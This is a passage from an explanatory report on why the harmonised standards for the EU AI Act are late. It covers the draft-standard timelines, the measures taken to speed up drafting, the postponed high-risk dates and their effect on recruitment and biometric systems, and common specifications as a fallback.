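| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Enquiry planned for January 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Open for comment in Germany, August to October 2026 |
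| Current number not confirmed | Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry planned for February 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision | Working draft, December 2025 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Redrafting after Commission review, December 2025 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft expected by early 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Working draft expected by early 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Enquiry planned by February 2026 |

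At least one of these plans was delayed by months. In December 2025, JTC 21 had a single draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight, and expected to send it to public enquiry on 23 January 2026. It later split the draft into three, and the German enquiry on human oversight did not open until August. In December 2025, prEN 18229-2 was the draft on accuracy and robustness, but the number now refers to the draft on transparency.

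Two other JTC 21 projects could mislead a company looking for a presumption of conformity. The committee is drafting prEN 18287 on the environmental impact of AI, but the Commission has not requested a standard on that subject. The committee also sent ISO/IEC 42001 to enquiry for adoption as a European standard, although the Commission has found that this standard does not meet the Act's rule on quality management.

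### Why the standards are late

In April 2025, the month of the first deadline, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) predicted delays. None of the requested standards had reached public enquiry. JTC 21 hoped to submit them over the summer, but the first, on quality management, went to enquiry only that autumn.

According to ETUC, Commission representatives at JTC 21's Copenhagen meeting in November 2025 blamed the delay mainly on a shortage of technical expertise. The newsletter's appeal for more contributions to the dataset standard supports this explanation. But about 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for the meeting, so the shortage is probably of people with the time and skill to write detailed requirements. The Commission also has an interest in this explanation, because it draws attention away from the request itself.

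The Commission sent that request in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. Drafters therefore worked without a final text or settled definitions. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 6* (2024), the Commission was still preparing an amendment in late 2024 to resolve difficulties drafters had raised, including the definition of risk. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief on the characteristics the standards should have, also came out that autumn. The early request helps explain why CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, but it does less to explain the drafts that were still unfinished two years after the Act entered into force.

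International standards saved less time than they often do. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) reports that JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC. This gave the committee more control over the content but also more work. The lack of a suitable international standard cannot fully explain the delay, though, because JTC 21 had to write its own quality management standard for that reason and still finished it before the others.

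The novelty of the subject probably matters more. A quality management standard mostly sets out procedures, which standards bodies have long experience of writing. The dataset standard must define how to measure whether data are representative, complete and correct, for products as different as hiring tools and medical devices. Cybersecurity has also proved difficult. The Commission reviewed a working draft in 2025 and asked for so many improvements that the team began a full rewrite.

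Reaching consensus takes time too. The risk management draft alone drew more than 400 "reconsideration requests", which the working group was still reviewing in December 2025. CEN and CENELEC evidently saw their procedures as part of the problem, since they changed several of them in autumn 2025.

### Measures to speed up the work

On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the requested standards have completed public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025).

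Two weeks later, the boards dropped the Formal Vote for drafts with a positive enquiry and asked JTC 21 to set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive each draft for final comments before the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC announced that the aim was to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

In November, JTC 21 presented a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. The Commission confirmed that it would assess every requested standard before public enquiry, so that drafters could correct legal problems earlier.

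Several members of the technical committee objected to the boards' decisions. They warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. A small drafting group makes important choices before most participants see the text, and its members are experts who are already active. Smaller organisations with little time for standards work could therefore lose influence. The group also adds none of the expertise the Commission said was missing.

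Skipping the Formal Vote could even cause delay, because the Commission may refuse to cite a standard that still conflicts with the AI Act. The early assessment reduces but does not remove this risk, because commenters may notice problems that the Commission missed.

EN 18286 apparently did not use the shortcut, since a catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC standard shows that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, almost five months after the enquiry ended. The Commission's October 2026 proposals on standardisation are meant to make the system faster and give smaller companies a larger role, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). They are unlikely to become law in time to help much with the current drafts.

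### How the Digital Omnibus changed the dates

Under the original AI Act, the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to make their start depend on the availability of harmonised standards and other support tools. It also proposed final dates, after which the rules would apply even if the standards were missing.

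Parliament and the Council kept the idea of a delay but chose fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That was six days before the Annex III rules would have started to apply.

Fixed dates let companies plan, whereas under the Commission's proposal they would have had to wait for a decision that the standards were ready. Fixed dates also remove an incentive to draft slowly. Company experts help write the standards, and under the proposal delays could have postponed their employers' duties. The disadvantage is that the rules will now apply on the fixed dates whether or not the standards exist.

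The main argument for postponement is that companies would otherwise have had to follow demanding rules without the technical detail they had been promised. Some would have built their own compliance systems and then rebuilt them when the standards arrived. In the recitals of the amending law, the European Union says that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks, which use AI for high-risk purposes such as credit scoring, welcomed the extra time.

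The argument against the delay is that harmonised standards are voluntary, so the Act could have applied without them. Job applicants and borrowers must now wait 16 months longer for its protections. The Commission's request for standards is about the duties of providers, but the delay also covers organisations that use high-risk systems. An employer, for example, does not need a technical standard to tell its workers that it is using such a system.

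There is a good case for delaying requirements such as accuracy and cybersecurity, where providers would have had to guess what level authorities would accept. The case is much weaker for simpler duties, such as keeping documentation or informing workers. Legislators could have let those duties start in 2026 and postponed only the requirements that depend heavily on standards.

### What the dates mean for a recruitment system

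Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. This is a high-risk use under Annex III, so the company's duties begin on 2 December 2027 if it puts the software on the market on or after that date. The later each standard arrives, the less time the company has to apply it.

| Case | Standard due or cited | Duties begin | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 30 April 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 15 months |
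| Revised request | 31 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 11 months |
| EN 18286 | 14 October 2026 | 2 December 2027 | About 14 months |
| Human oversight, estimate | Late June 2027 | 2 December 2027 | About 5 months |

The requests set deadlines for delivery, and citation would have come later. The company has 16 months between the publication of EN 18286 in July 2026 and the start of the duties, slightly more than the first plan allowed. Without the postponement, the Commission would have cited the standard ten weeks after the duties began.

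The estimate for human oversight assumes that the draft will move as fast as EN 18286, which took almost nine months from the end of its enquiry to citation. The German comment period on the draft ended on 7 October 2026. At the same pace, any standard whose enquiry ends after mid-March 2027 would miss the December date. For AI in regulated products, the cut-off is mid-November 2027.

One standard is a weak basis for a forecast. Skipping the Formal Vote could save several months, but the Commission may need longer to assess technical standards than a standard on management procedures.

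The company can start applying EN 18286 now. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes that the standard also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. But the company should not expect a presumption that the software itself meets the requirements on those subjects. For those requirements, it can work from the draft standards, keep evidence of its own tests and check the final texts when they appear.

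Under Article 43 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, providers of recruitment systems check their own compliance, whether or not they follow harmonised standards. This company therefore does not have to hire an outside assessor, even when standards are missing.

### Why biometric systems are different

The rule is stricter for the biometric systems in Annex III, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. A provider that has applied harmonised standards covering the requirements can either check its own system or use a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. If the standards do not exist, or the provider applies them only in part, Article 43 requires assessment by a notified body. When police or migration authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

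EN 18286 does not change this, because it covers the provider's quality management, not the requirements for the system itself. If the other standards are still missing in December 2027, a company with a new biometric system will need an outside assessment before selling it. This could cause a queue, since late national preparations for conformity assessment were another reason for the postponement. The assessors would also have to judge systems without the standards meant to make their judgements consistent. People subject to biometric systems may still benefit, because an independent organisation would examine systems that providers could otherwise check themselves.

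### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 lets the Commission itself write technical rules, known as common specifications. Providers that follow them get a presumption of conformity, as they would with a cited harmonised standard. Other providers have to justify that their own solutions are at least equivalent, so common specifications put more pressure on companies than voluntary standards do.

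The Commission can use this power only under certain conditions. One possible ground is that the standards organisations missed the deadline in a request, which has already happened. The Commission must also not have cited a harmonised standard covering the same requirements, nor expect to cite one within a reasonable period. This second condition is harder to meet while CEN and CENELEC are still working on the drafts. If the Commission later cites a standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

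It is unconfirmed whether the European Commission plans any common specifications for the AI Act. Its FAQ on AI standards covers harmonised standards and codes of practice but does not mention common specifications. If the Commission wrote its own specifications, it would not need to seek consensus among national standards bodies. But it would still need technical experts, whose shortage it blames for the delay, and many of the best qualified are already working on the drafts in JTC 21.
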